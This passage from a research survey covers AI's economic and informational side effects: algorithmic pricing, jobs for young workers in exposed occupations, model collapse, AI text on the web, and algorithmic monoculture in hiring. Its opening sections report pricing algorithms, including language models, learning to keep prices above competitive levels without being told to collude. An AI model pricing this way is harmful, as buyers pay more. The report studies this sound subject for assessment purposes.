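The simulated algorithms learned very slowly, needing about 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting. That would take eight years if a firm changed its price every five minutes. Profits started to rise well before the algorithms settled, and firms could train their software in a simulated market before using it. Such training would help only partly, because an algorithm mostly learns to coordinate with one particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained algorithms new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 percent. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, so an authority that broke up such a pair might not keep prices down for long.

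Newer methods can also learn faster. Q-learning treats each price separately, so learning about $1.50 doesn't change its estimate for $1.51. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested algorithms that use the similarity between neighbouring prices. In some runs, they learned to collude much faster than the original algorithms, though still in the same simplified market.

Pricing experiments with language models have also produced prices above the competitive level, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, which cites Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). A language model does not have to start from an empty table, as a Q-learning algorithm does. Its training text includes a great deal about business, probably including warnings about price wars, so it may avoid undercutting without having to learn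 this from its own losses. That weakens the objection about learning time, but high prices also become harder to explain. A Q-learning algorithm's whole strategy is in its table, where a researcher can look up its response to any price. A language model's response can depend on how the shop owner words the instructions, so testing the model alone covers only part of what determines the price.

Another doubt is that the simulated rivals usually ran the same kind of algorithm. Tacit collusion requires coordination, which may be harder between different programs. Calvano and colleagues left this open. However, firms that buy software from one dominant supplier run the same program, as many landlords did with RealPage. Changes in the market hindered the algorithms more than anything else the researchers tried. When a competitor entered and left at random, the profit gain fell below 60 percent.

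### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to competition after pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. The researchers had no list of the stations that adopted the software, so they tried to identify them from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. About 30 percent of stations showed such changes in several measures within four weeks, mostly in the middle of 2017.

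Simply comparing these stations with the others could mislead, because an owner might buy software when business is already improving. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. Headquarters decides for a whole chain, so its decision should depend little on conditions at any one station.

Adopting the software raised margins, the difference between the retail price and the wholesale cost, but only at stations that had local competitors. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have profited too. In a 2020 version of the paper, Assad and colleagues looked at places with exactly two stations. Margins did not change when one of the two adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent when both did.

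A 28 percent rise in the margin raises the price by a much smaller percentage. On a litre that sells for €1.50 with a margin of 8 cents, it adds just over 2 cents. Someone who buys 1,000 litres a year would pay about €22 more and probably not notice.

The margins also rose gradually, which *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* interprets as a sign that the algorithms were learning. But the study had to infer who used the software from prices alone, so it cannot establish how the software worked. Engineers at a supplier could have designed it to avoid price wars, and margins might have risen in a similar way. The study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition in a real market, but much weaker evidence that the algorithms learned to do so on their own.

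### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence about jobs comes from ADP, which runs payroll for many US employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated a study they first published in August 2025. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms, and divided occupations into five groups by exposure, a score for how much of the work AI could speed up.

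Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If young workers in exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, there would be 1.10 of them today for every one in 2022. There are 0.89, so the shortfall is:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19 percent

The same calculation gave 15 percent with data up to July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent. The firms hired fewer young people than before but did not let more of them go, and the base pay of those they employed changed little. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly have Anthropic's Claude do a task for them, rather than help them with it.

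In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found a similar pattern in the US Census Bureau's administrative records from employers across the country. In the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed groups was about 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services and differ most for education, health and public administration, where changes in how the survey weights its answers may account for some of the difference. ADP's sample also contains few very small firms, and some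 young people may have found similar work at firms outside it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured how much of the difference AI caused.

### Interest rates, education and the pandemic

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Firms often expand less when borrowing costs more, and people looking for their first job suffer most when firms stop hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore adjusted for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. The estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed, barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Rates have since stabilised and fallen, while the gap has kept widening. Their February note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), also argues that interest rates affect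 employment generally but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more.

This adjustment is imperfect because the interest-rate measure comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. It could miss the effect on a software company that stopped hiring when raising money from investors became expensive. Tucker, using a different method, estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment by mid-2025.

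Education makes a much bigger difference. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the estimated decline, from 18 to 9 percentage points. With further adjustments for interest rates and remote work, the decline is 8 points and no longer statistically significant. This could mean that graduates fared badly for a few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, so it is better to treat the estimate as a range of 9 to 18 points than as a single number.

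The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when office staff could work from home, and part of their later decline was a return to normal. But by November 2022, young workers in these occupations had already returned to roughly the relative position they held in 2018 and 2019. They have since fallen about 17 points below it, which a return to normal would not explain.

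*How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, part of the US central bank, compared AI with other possible causes of rising youth unemployment, including a general fall in demand for labour and the decline of manufacturing jobs. According to Higher Ed Dive, the bank's economists attributed roughly a third of the rise in unemployment at ages 18 to 24 to employers' growing demand for AI skills. On this account, AI can hurt beginners without doing their work, because employers ask more of them.

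### Why the Danish results look different

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, studied people and workplaces that use AI chatbots. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks, and linked the answers to official employment records. They used difference-in-differences to compare users with similar non-users. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on earnings or hours, with enough precision to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Chatbots had no effect on earnings even for people who used them daily or reported large time savings. However, some users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Some had also moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to affect average earnings.

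Most of this is compatible with the American findings. A firm can keep its current staff's pay and hours unchanged while hiring fewer beginners, which is roughly the pattern in the ADP data.

The evidence conflicts on hiring. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. If chatbots were replacing young workers, we would expect the largest decline where employers encouraged chatbot use most.

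One possible reply is that the comparison workplaces used AI as well. About 40 percent of workers had used chatbots at work even where their employer didn't promote them, though only about 7 percent used them daily. Another is that employers without chatbots also cut back on hiring, because they expected to need fewer people soon or were losing business to firms that used AI. Either way, comparing workplaces would miss some of the effect. Both replies are plausible, but nobody has shown that they account for the result. The simpler explanation is that something other than AI caused most of the Danish decline up to 2024.

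The two studies also cover different periods. The Danish data end in December 2024, when workers mainly used AI as a chatbot. Current systems can carry out multi-step work in a browser or office software, and the American gap grew between 2025 and 2026. But timing cannot fully explain the different results. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports evidence from résumés that junior employment fell by about 9 percent, relative to other firms, at US firms that advertised for staff to integrate generative AI. The fall came within six quarters of early 2023, which is inside the Danish study's period. A firm that recruits such specialists has probably changed more than one that only encourages staff to use chatbots. It may also differ from other firms in ways unrelated to AI, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements reliably show which firms use the tools.

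The newest estimates cover the summer of 2026. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Unemployment among new graduates always rises in summer, so the paper compares June, July and August with the same months in earlier years. It finds no significant increase, either over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one as unemployed raises the rate by nearly two percentage points but does not change this conclusion.

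This is reassuring about unemployment, but it does not refute the payroll data. A graduate who trained as a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed. The survey also includes relatively few young people in any one occupation, so sampling noise could hide a moderate change.

### What counts as an exposed job

Both the ADP study and the choice of Danish occupations rely on exposure scores that Eloundou and colleagues produced in 2023. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if a general AI system can do this alone, one half if it would need extra software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 if AI cannot do it.

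The choice of one half has a large effect. Imagine a job with 30 percent of its time in tasks that score 1, 40 percent in tasks that need extra software, and 30 percent in tasks that AI cannot speed up. Its exposure is:

0.30 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 50 percent

Exposure would be 30 percent if software that nobody has built yet earned no credit, and 70 percent if it earned full credit. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rebuilt the index with seven newer models and found that most of the difference from the 2023 scores came from tasks in this middle category. Their main version counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores do when such software earns half credit, but more when it earns none. They argue that no data can settle how much credit is right, because the question is how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today.

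Measures based on how people use AI have different weaknesses. Records of Claude conversations cover only one company's users, and adjusting the index to match these records moves exposure towards better-paid occupations. Anthropic's measure also sets a task to zero if the 2023 scores rated it as unexposed, even if people often use Claude for it, so the measure is not an independent check on those scores.

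These choices matter a great deal to a government deciding which workers to retrain, but they have less effect on the finding about young Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other exposure measures, and under each one employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group fell by 10 to 13 percent. But highly exposed occupations are disproportionately well-paid office work, so anything else that reduced office hiring after 2022 could produce a similar decline under several measures.

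### Which of these changes are safety problems?

A safety assessment of pricing software should cover learning algorithms that set prices above competitive levels, because buyers then pay more even when no firm intends it. A developer can test for this by running the software against simulated competitors, and can change the design if the problem appears. An assessor can leave out ordinary price rises, such as a hotel charging more during a festival.

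So far, most of the evidence about jobs describes ordinary economic change. Earlier technologies also reduced hiring in some occupations and increased it elsewhere, and total employment in the ADP data is still growing. Being shut out of a chosen career at 23 is still a serious loss, but governments are better placed to respond to it than the developer of any single model. The case for treating job losses as a safety problem would be much stronger if the losses spread to experienced workers or came too fast for people to move into other work.

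The loss of junior jobs could affect safety more directly. *Execution and Evaluation* argues that people learn to recognise correct work largely by doing junior tasks and making mistakes. A young accountant who spends two years finding errors in ledgers may later notice when an AI system's accounts are wrong. If firms stop hiring beginners because AI does the junior work, they may eventually run short of people who can check that work. This shortage would appear late in employment figures, since today's experienced staff can go on checking for years. An assessor could look for the problem sooner by testing whether new recruits who rely heavily on AI can still find the errors in its work.

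## What do AI systems do to shared data and knowledge?

To check an AI system's answer, people need a source such as an encyclopedia or a forum where experts correct one another. AI developers train their models on much of the same material. When people publish AI-generated text, it becomes part of the material used to train later models and inform later readers. When people ask a chatbot instead of a forum, the forum may lose the questions and answers that made it useful. Both effects are externalities, because a person who saves an hour with a chatbot bears almost none of the harm to later users of these shared sources.

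### A hundred heights

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. A simple example shows the mechanism. Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 people from a population with an average height of 170 centimetres and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 centimetres, then fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to the measurements. The researcher discards the measurements, draws 100 artificial heights from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats the process.

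The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve under which the observed heights would have been most probable. The curve's variance, which is the square of its standard deviation, equals the average squared distance of the heights from their own average. This tends to be slightly too small, because a sample lies closer to its own average than to the population's. For n heights, the expected variance is (n − 1)/n of the true value, or 0.99 here, and the shortfall compounds over 100 rounds:

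0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

So the expected variance falls to about 37 percent of the original. Most runs lose more than this, because a few that happen to keep a wide spread pull up the average. In the median run, only about 13 percent of the variance is left, and the standard deviation has shrunk from 10 centimetres to about 3.6. The centre of the curve also shifts, often by several centimetres, because each round carries over the sampling errors of the last. In the final model, nearly everyone is about the same height, and that height may differ from the original average.

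Using an unbiased estimate of the variance does not prevent this. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 keeps the expected variance at its original value, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance in any single run still shrinks to zero. A variance that rises by 10 percent and then falls by 10 percent ends at 99 percent of where it began, and hundreds of random rises and falls reduce it in the same way. After 100 rounds, the median run has kept about 36 percent of its original variance. Because there is only one web, a typical run matters more than the average over many runs.

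*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that the number of rounds collapse takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples in each round. With a million heights in each round, the damage that took 100 rounds above would take about a million rounds.

Rare items disappear much sooner. A word that appears once in a million-word text has about a 37 percent chance of being absent from the next million words, and once it has gone it cannot come back. Suresh and colleagues proved that a word with λ appearances in the original text survives k rounds with a probability of at least:

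1 − e^(−λ/k)

Over ten rounds, this gives a word that appeared five times at least about a 39 percent chance of surviving, and makes a word that appeared a thousand times almost certain to survive. The early damage therefore falls on unusual words and little-known facts, which hardly affect a model's average score.

### From bell curves to language models

Much of the public concern about model collapse comes from experiments by Shumailov and colleagues, published in *Nature*. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated a continuation of each block of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) in the articles, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. The researchers trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for nine generations.

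Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about churches, though it muddled their dates. The ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations also did worse at predicting real Wikipedia text, although they still learned part of the task. When the researchers penalised repetition, in case repeated phrases were the cause, the models got worse.

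In another version of the experiment, Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10 percent of the original articles into the training data for every generation, and performance fell only slightly. Real developers are much closer to this situation than to the first one, since they can keep the text they already have. The use of beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, probably also sped up the decline, because it made each artificial dataset less varied than the model could have produced.

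### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether throwing away old data causes model collapse. They trained small language models from scratch on children's stories written by earlier OpenAI models. When each generation's output replaced the previous data, the error on test stories rose from one generation to the next. When the output was added to the existing data, the error stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data does not fully explain this difference, because a purely artificial dataset that grew at the same rate still produced worse and worse models, though more slowly.

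The height example shows why keeping the data helps so much. Keep the 100 real heights, add 100 artificial ones in each round, and fit the curve to everything so far. By the tenth fit, the newest heights make up only a tenth of the data, so errors in them move the curve much less. In general, fit number j multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100 × j²), where the earlier procedure multiplied it by 0.99 every time. The losses shrink so fast that even an endless series of rounds removes less than 2 percent of the variance:

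(1/100) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...) ≈ 0.016

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression, which fits straight-line relationships to data. The error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replace old data, but stays within a fixed limit if data accumulate.

A model can stay below such a limit and still get worse. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, the error rose slowly even though they kept all the data. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that a model trained on accumulated real and artificial data ends up worse than one trained on real data alone.

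In practice, models are also trained on one another's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of such models and concludes that collapse depends on where the data come from. A model trained only on artificial text can avoid collapse if the model that wrote the text was trained on stable sources. But a model will collapse if any chain of training data leads back to a model without a stable source. The percentage of AI text in a training set is therefore by itself a poor measure of this risk.

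### Eight definitions of collapse

Researchers sometimes disagree about model collapse because they mean different things by it. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, identifies eight definitions in 28 publications. By the strictest standard, any increase in error is a collapse. Other definitions require the error to grow without limit, the model's output to lose variety, or rare cases to disappear. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it reported a collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same result as evidence that accumulating data prevents one.

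The height example has the same ambiguity. If the fitting method divides by 99, the expected squared error in the curve's centre grows without limit, but if it divides by 100, that error levels off at the population's original variance. Someone who defined collapse as unlimited error would find it only in the first case, even though both methods end with a curve that has no spread.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on developers deleting their old data, which they consider unrealistic. But they take the loss of rare cases seriously, as do Shumailov and colleagues, who point out that improbable events often matter most to marginalised groups. To detect this loss, evaluators should test a model on uncommon languages, diseases or dialects and compare its scores with those of older models, because a stable average score would not rule it out.

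The type of artificial text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studied a single round of training at a much larger scale than the early experiments. Training on web pages that a model had rephrased did not degrade performance, but training on textbook-style material that a model had composed produced some of the patterns of collapse. A rephrased page probably keeps most of the original author's facts, whereas a model that writes a textbook has to supply the facts itself. The study does not show what happens over repeated rounds, but developers who choose their artificial data carefully face very different risks from those who collect it from the web without knowing what it is.

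### How much of the web is AI text?

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly saves a large sample of the public web, and many developers build training data from its archive. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million archived pages from 2019 to 2026. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then.

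The share varies widely by language and type of site. Visokay and colleagues put it at 33 percent for pages only in English and 17 percent for pages with no English. It was about 30 percent on .com sites and 6 percent on .gov and .edu sites.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, found significant signs of AI authorship in 10 percent of English-language pages from July 2026. This is less than a third of Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English. Both teams used Common Crawl and had one AI detector in common. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with very little text and corrected for the detectors' errors, including missed AI text, while Pew reported the share of pages that its detector flagged. These choices could account for some of the gap, but neither team has shown how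 much. Until someone does, it is safer to say that AI has helped to write somewhere between a tenth and a third of English pages. The trend is less uncertain, since both teams found a steady rise and the lowest shares on government and university sites.

Old pages also lower the total. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, Pew Research Center's figure was 35 percent. However, Pew could find a date on only 10 to 15 percent of pages, and pages with dates, such as news stories and blog posts, may not be typical of the rest.

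Developers filter web pages before they train on them, but AI text gets through. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports detector estimates of the amount of AI text in FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, two large training datasets made from Common Crawl. The estimates were flat until the end of 2022 and then rose sharply. These datasets also contain pages from as far back as 2013, and in that respect they resemble the experiments in which researchers kept the original data. This is a reason to expect a gradual loss of quality more than a sudden failure.

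Smaller languages have less human writing to dilute machine-generated text. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) describes collections of web text in South Slavic languages. For the western group, which includes Croatian and Slovenian, researchers checked the 250 websites that contributed the most text and discarded the bad ones. This removed 1 percent of the texts collected in 2021 and 2022, but 15 percent of those from 2024. The researchers consider text-generation tools the likely cause, but they were checking for poor or automatic content in general and did not establish who or what wrote each page. The cleaning took human labour, which fell to people other than those who had filled the websites with text.

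### Uploads, streams and listeners

The amount of AI material in a collection can differ greatly from the amount that people see or hear. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), an October announcement from the French music streaming service Deezer, reports that the service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. Yet these tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams.

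AI tracks get even less genuine listening than their share of streams suggests. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, with plays faked to collect royalties. If that rate still applied, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams on the service. Judging the effect on listeners by AI tracks' share of uploads would therefore overestimate it more than a hundredfold.

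These low numbers partly reflect Deezer's decision to remove the AI tracks it detects from its recommendations and editorial playlists. A service that recommended them freely could have the same uploads and far more listening. Deezer also sells its detection technology to other companies, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasise how much AI music is uploaded, but less reason to understate how much people listen to it.

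In October 2026, nearly 57 percent of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). In a survey published with that figure, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. The two groups were different people, but the contrast suggests that many listeners do not recognise AI music. Because one track in a library of a thousand is enough to count, AI music can reach many people who listen to very little of it.

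An assessor has to choose the measure that fits the harm. Faked streams can take money from musicians even if nobody hears the tracks, unless the service detects the fraud and withholds payment, as Deezer does. Effects on people's taste in music depend on streams by real listeners. The number of uploads matters most to anyone who has to store and sort the tracks, or train a model on them.

Readers of the web probably see less AI text than its overall share of 24 percent implies, because the sites they are most likely to reach contain less of it. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. The least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and clubs, account for almost four-fifths of the growth in AI text. On the best-connected sites, AI text makes up only about 12 percent. Those sites hold about 4 percent of the pages, but a person who followed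 links at random would spend about 30 percent of their time on them. A developer who collects pages indiscriminately, however, gets the full 24 percent.

### Stack Overflow

Machine-written text would matter less if people kept producing new material at the old rate. On Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, the number of new questions per month has fallen by more than 99 percent from its peak. The site received 207,204 in March 2014, its busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*.

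AI did not cause all of the decline in questions on Stack Overflow. *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg's chart of the monthly totals, shows that the number of questions peaked long before generative AI. The recent decline has been much faster than the one before ChatGPT. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reported 3,862 questions in December 2025, 78 percent fewer than a year earlier. The monthly total then fell by another 63 percent in seven months. The most obvious explanation is that programmers can now get answers from an AI assistant inside the software where they write code. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' comparison with Russian and Chinese sites dates from 2023, so it supports attributing only the first part of this decline to ChatGPT.

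Fewer questions do not necessarily mean less knowledge. Thousands of beginners used to ask things that others had already answered, and little is lost if a chatbot answers them instead. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes early evidence for this view from Sharma and Li, who studied 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. They counted a question as novel if its topic labels had never appeared together before, which usually means that a programmer is combining tools in a way nobody has documented. After ChatGPT's release, novel questions rose by 3.9 percent, or about 1,672 a month.

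That reassurance no longer holds. The monthly increase alone was larger than the total number of questions in July 2026, so the site must now be receiving far fewer novel ones. Sharma's own concern is that AI systems are "thinning the source that created them".

Many programmers now work through new problems with a chatbot, so the solutions stay in private conversations. The company that runs the chatbot may be able to learn from them, but rival developers, researchers and other programmers cannot read or correct them. The public may lose access to knowledge even if the total amount grows. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of real people's interactions with AI to become more valuable as generated text fills the web, and they see an advantage for developers who started early.

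### Wikipedia's readers and crawlers

Wikipedia has lost readers much more slowly. Its human page views between March and August 2025 were 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. The web analytics company Similarweb estimates that monthly visits were 23 percent lower in 2025 than in 2022, a loss of more than 1.1 billion visits a month.

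The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, partly blames the fall in visits on chatbots and search engines that answer people's questions without sending them to the site. A writer in The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, doubts that AI summaries are the main cause and sees a broader generational change. Nobody has convincingly separated these explanations, because the data look the same whether a young person watches a video instead of reading an article or an older person reads a summary above the search results.

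Even the size of the decline in readers is uncertain, because some crawlers (programs that copy web pages) now imitate human readers to avoid detection. In May 2025, a surge of apparent readers from Brazil turned out to be bots. Wikimedia counts undetected bots as people, so if disguised crawlers are becoming more common, the loss of human readers is larger than the official figure.

Bots that Wikimedia and others do recognise already make up a large share of Wikipedia's traffic. The Pew Research Center reports that crawlers, AI bots and other automated visitors viewed more than 88 billion pages in 2025. That is nearly half of what people viewed in an average year over the past decade, which was roughly 185 billion pages, or about 508 million a day. These bots use Wikipedia's servers but don't donate or correct articles.

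404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that Wikimedia's larger worry is that fewer visits will lead to fewer volunteers and donors. This is plausible, since new editors presumably start as readers, but an 8 percent loss of readers might reduce editing by far less than 8 percent, because someone who looks up a date and leaves was unlikely to become an editor. The number of new editors who are still active after a few months would be a better warning sign than page views, and it can be counted from Wikipedia's public editing records. Losing volunteers and donors would also hurt AI users, since chatbots rely on the same articles for many of their answers.

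### When sites shut crawlers out

Website owners can respond by refusing access. The simplest way is to list the crawlers that should stay away in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, and the file does not stop a crawler that poses as a human reader. A login or paywall gives firmer protection, but it also keeps out people who will not register or pay.

Blocking crawlers limits a site owner's costs and protects its income, but it can make the shared supply of data worse. Archives such as Common Crawl, and the researchers who depend on them, also lose access to the pages. The publishers with most to protect are often those that pay people to write, while someone who fills a website with generated text has little reason to block crawlers. If AI wrote 20 of 100 open pages and the owners of 20 human-written pages close them, AI's share of the remaining 80 rises from 20 to 25 percent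 without any new AI text. This could account for some of the measured growth in AI text, because neither Pew nor Visokay and colleagues can sample pages that Common Crawl cannot reach.

Large AI companies can pay for access to closed sites, and they may still hold copies from before the sites closed. A university group building a model for a small language usually has neither the money nor the copies, so it has to work with whatever data remains open and clean it by hand.

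## What happens when many people rely on the same few models?

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that share components such as training data. The name comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. Researchers have studied hiring most closely, because many employers buy their screening software from a few suppliers. In May 2023, more than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). Some landlords similarly rely on the same software to set rents.

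*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a monoculture can do harm in ordinary conditions, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the method each user had before. The comparison with farming is therefore incomplete, because it suggests that a monoculture does no harm until a disease arrives.

### A better algorithm that leaves its users worse off

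In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. The two firms' recruiters make independent mistakes, and the algorithm makes slightly fewer mistakes than a recruiter.

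Suppose there are three candidates, worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to either firm. A recruiter ranks the best one first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard formula for error-prone rankings, an average hire is then worth the following amount to a firm:

| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
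| Firm uses a recruiter | $124,150 | $122,890 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $127,660 | $123,580 |

A firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both choose it, and each ends up with $123,580 instead of the $124,150 it would have had if both had kept their recruiters.

If an algorithm is exactly as accurate as a recruiter, a firm that hires after a rival has used the algorithm does better on average with its own recruiter than with the same algorithm. When the recruiter and the algorithm would have the same favourite, the rival has already hired that candidate, and the firm loses nothing on average by sharing the algorithm. When their favourites differ, a firm with its own recruiter gets the recruiter's first choice, while a firm that shares the algorithm has to take the algorithm's second choice, who is worse on average.

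If the algorithm gradually improves, at some point its extra accuracy exactly makes up for the lost independence, and the firm does equally well with either method. But the rival, using the same algorithm, is now also more likely to have already hired the best candidate, so the firm does worse than when both used recruiters. If the algorithm is slightly better still, both firms adopt it, though both would be better off if neither did.

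This proves that the trap can exist, but not that it is common or severe. In the example, the trap exists only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59 and 60.5 percent of the time. At 72 percent, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm, and an average hire is worth about $132,700. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the total loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) describe a related limit. If firms choose their methods freely, the best possible result is at most twice as good as the one they reach. That limit still allows half the possible value to be lost, but they add that the loss is usually much smaller.

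These limits concern the total value of the people hired. They say little about an applicant whom every firm turns away.

### Counting the people whom every system fails

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure for that problem, which they call outcome homogenisation:

outcome homogenisation = observed share of people failed by every system ÷ share expected if the systems failed independently

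Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of applicants. If their errors are independent, all three wrongly reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, of applicants. If they share one model, that share is 20 percent, which is 25 times as high. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an auditor who examined them one at a time would find no difference.

The ratio can mislead when reported without the share of people affected. If each employer wrongly rejected 60 percent of applicants, sharing a model would shut out 60 percent entirely, yet the ratio would be only 0.6 ÷ 0.216, or about 2.8.

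Joint failures can also exceed the independence baseline because some cases are harder than others for any system. Suppose a quarter of applicants have unusual careers, and each employer's software misjudges them 70 percent of the time and everyone else about 3 percent of the time. The average error rate is still 20 percent. Even if the three programs have nothing in common, they will all reject about 8.6 percent of applicants, which gives a ratio of nearly 11. A high ratio by itself is therefore weak evidence that shared components caused the failures. The applicant is rejected by all three employers either way, but buying from a different vendor won't help if the case is hard for every vendor's software.

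Experiments that vary the components can separate these explanations. In *Picking on the Same Person*, systems that shared training data reliably failed more of the same people than systems that did not. Results were mixed for foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. Training only a small final layer on top of a fixed model led to more homogeneous outcomes than adjusting the whole model, so whether two companies that start from the same model fail the same people may depend on how they adapt it.

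### Speech, faces and skin lesions

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in commercial services. They used an audit that had tested services from firms including Google, Microsoft and Amazon from 2020 to 2022, on 11 datasets of speech, text and facial expressions. On every dataset, three competing services all failed on the same items more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

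The size of the excess varied widely. On one set of spoken commands, the three services had error rates of 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 percent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7 percent of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9 percent, a ratio of about 5. On another set, with much lower error rates, the ratio was around 200, but all three failed on only 0.2 percent of recordings. The first result would matter far more to people choosing a voice assistant.

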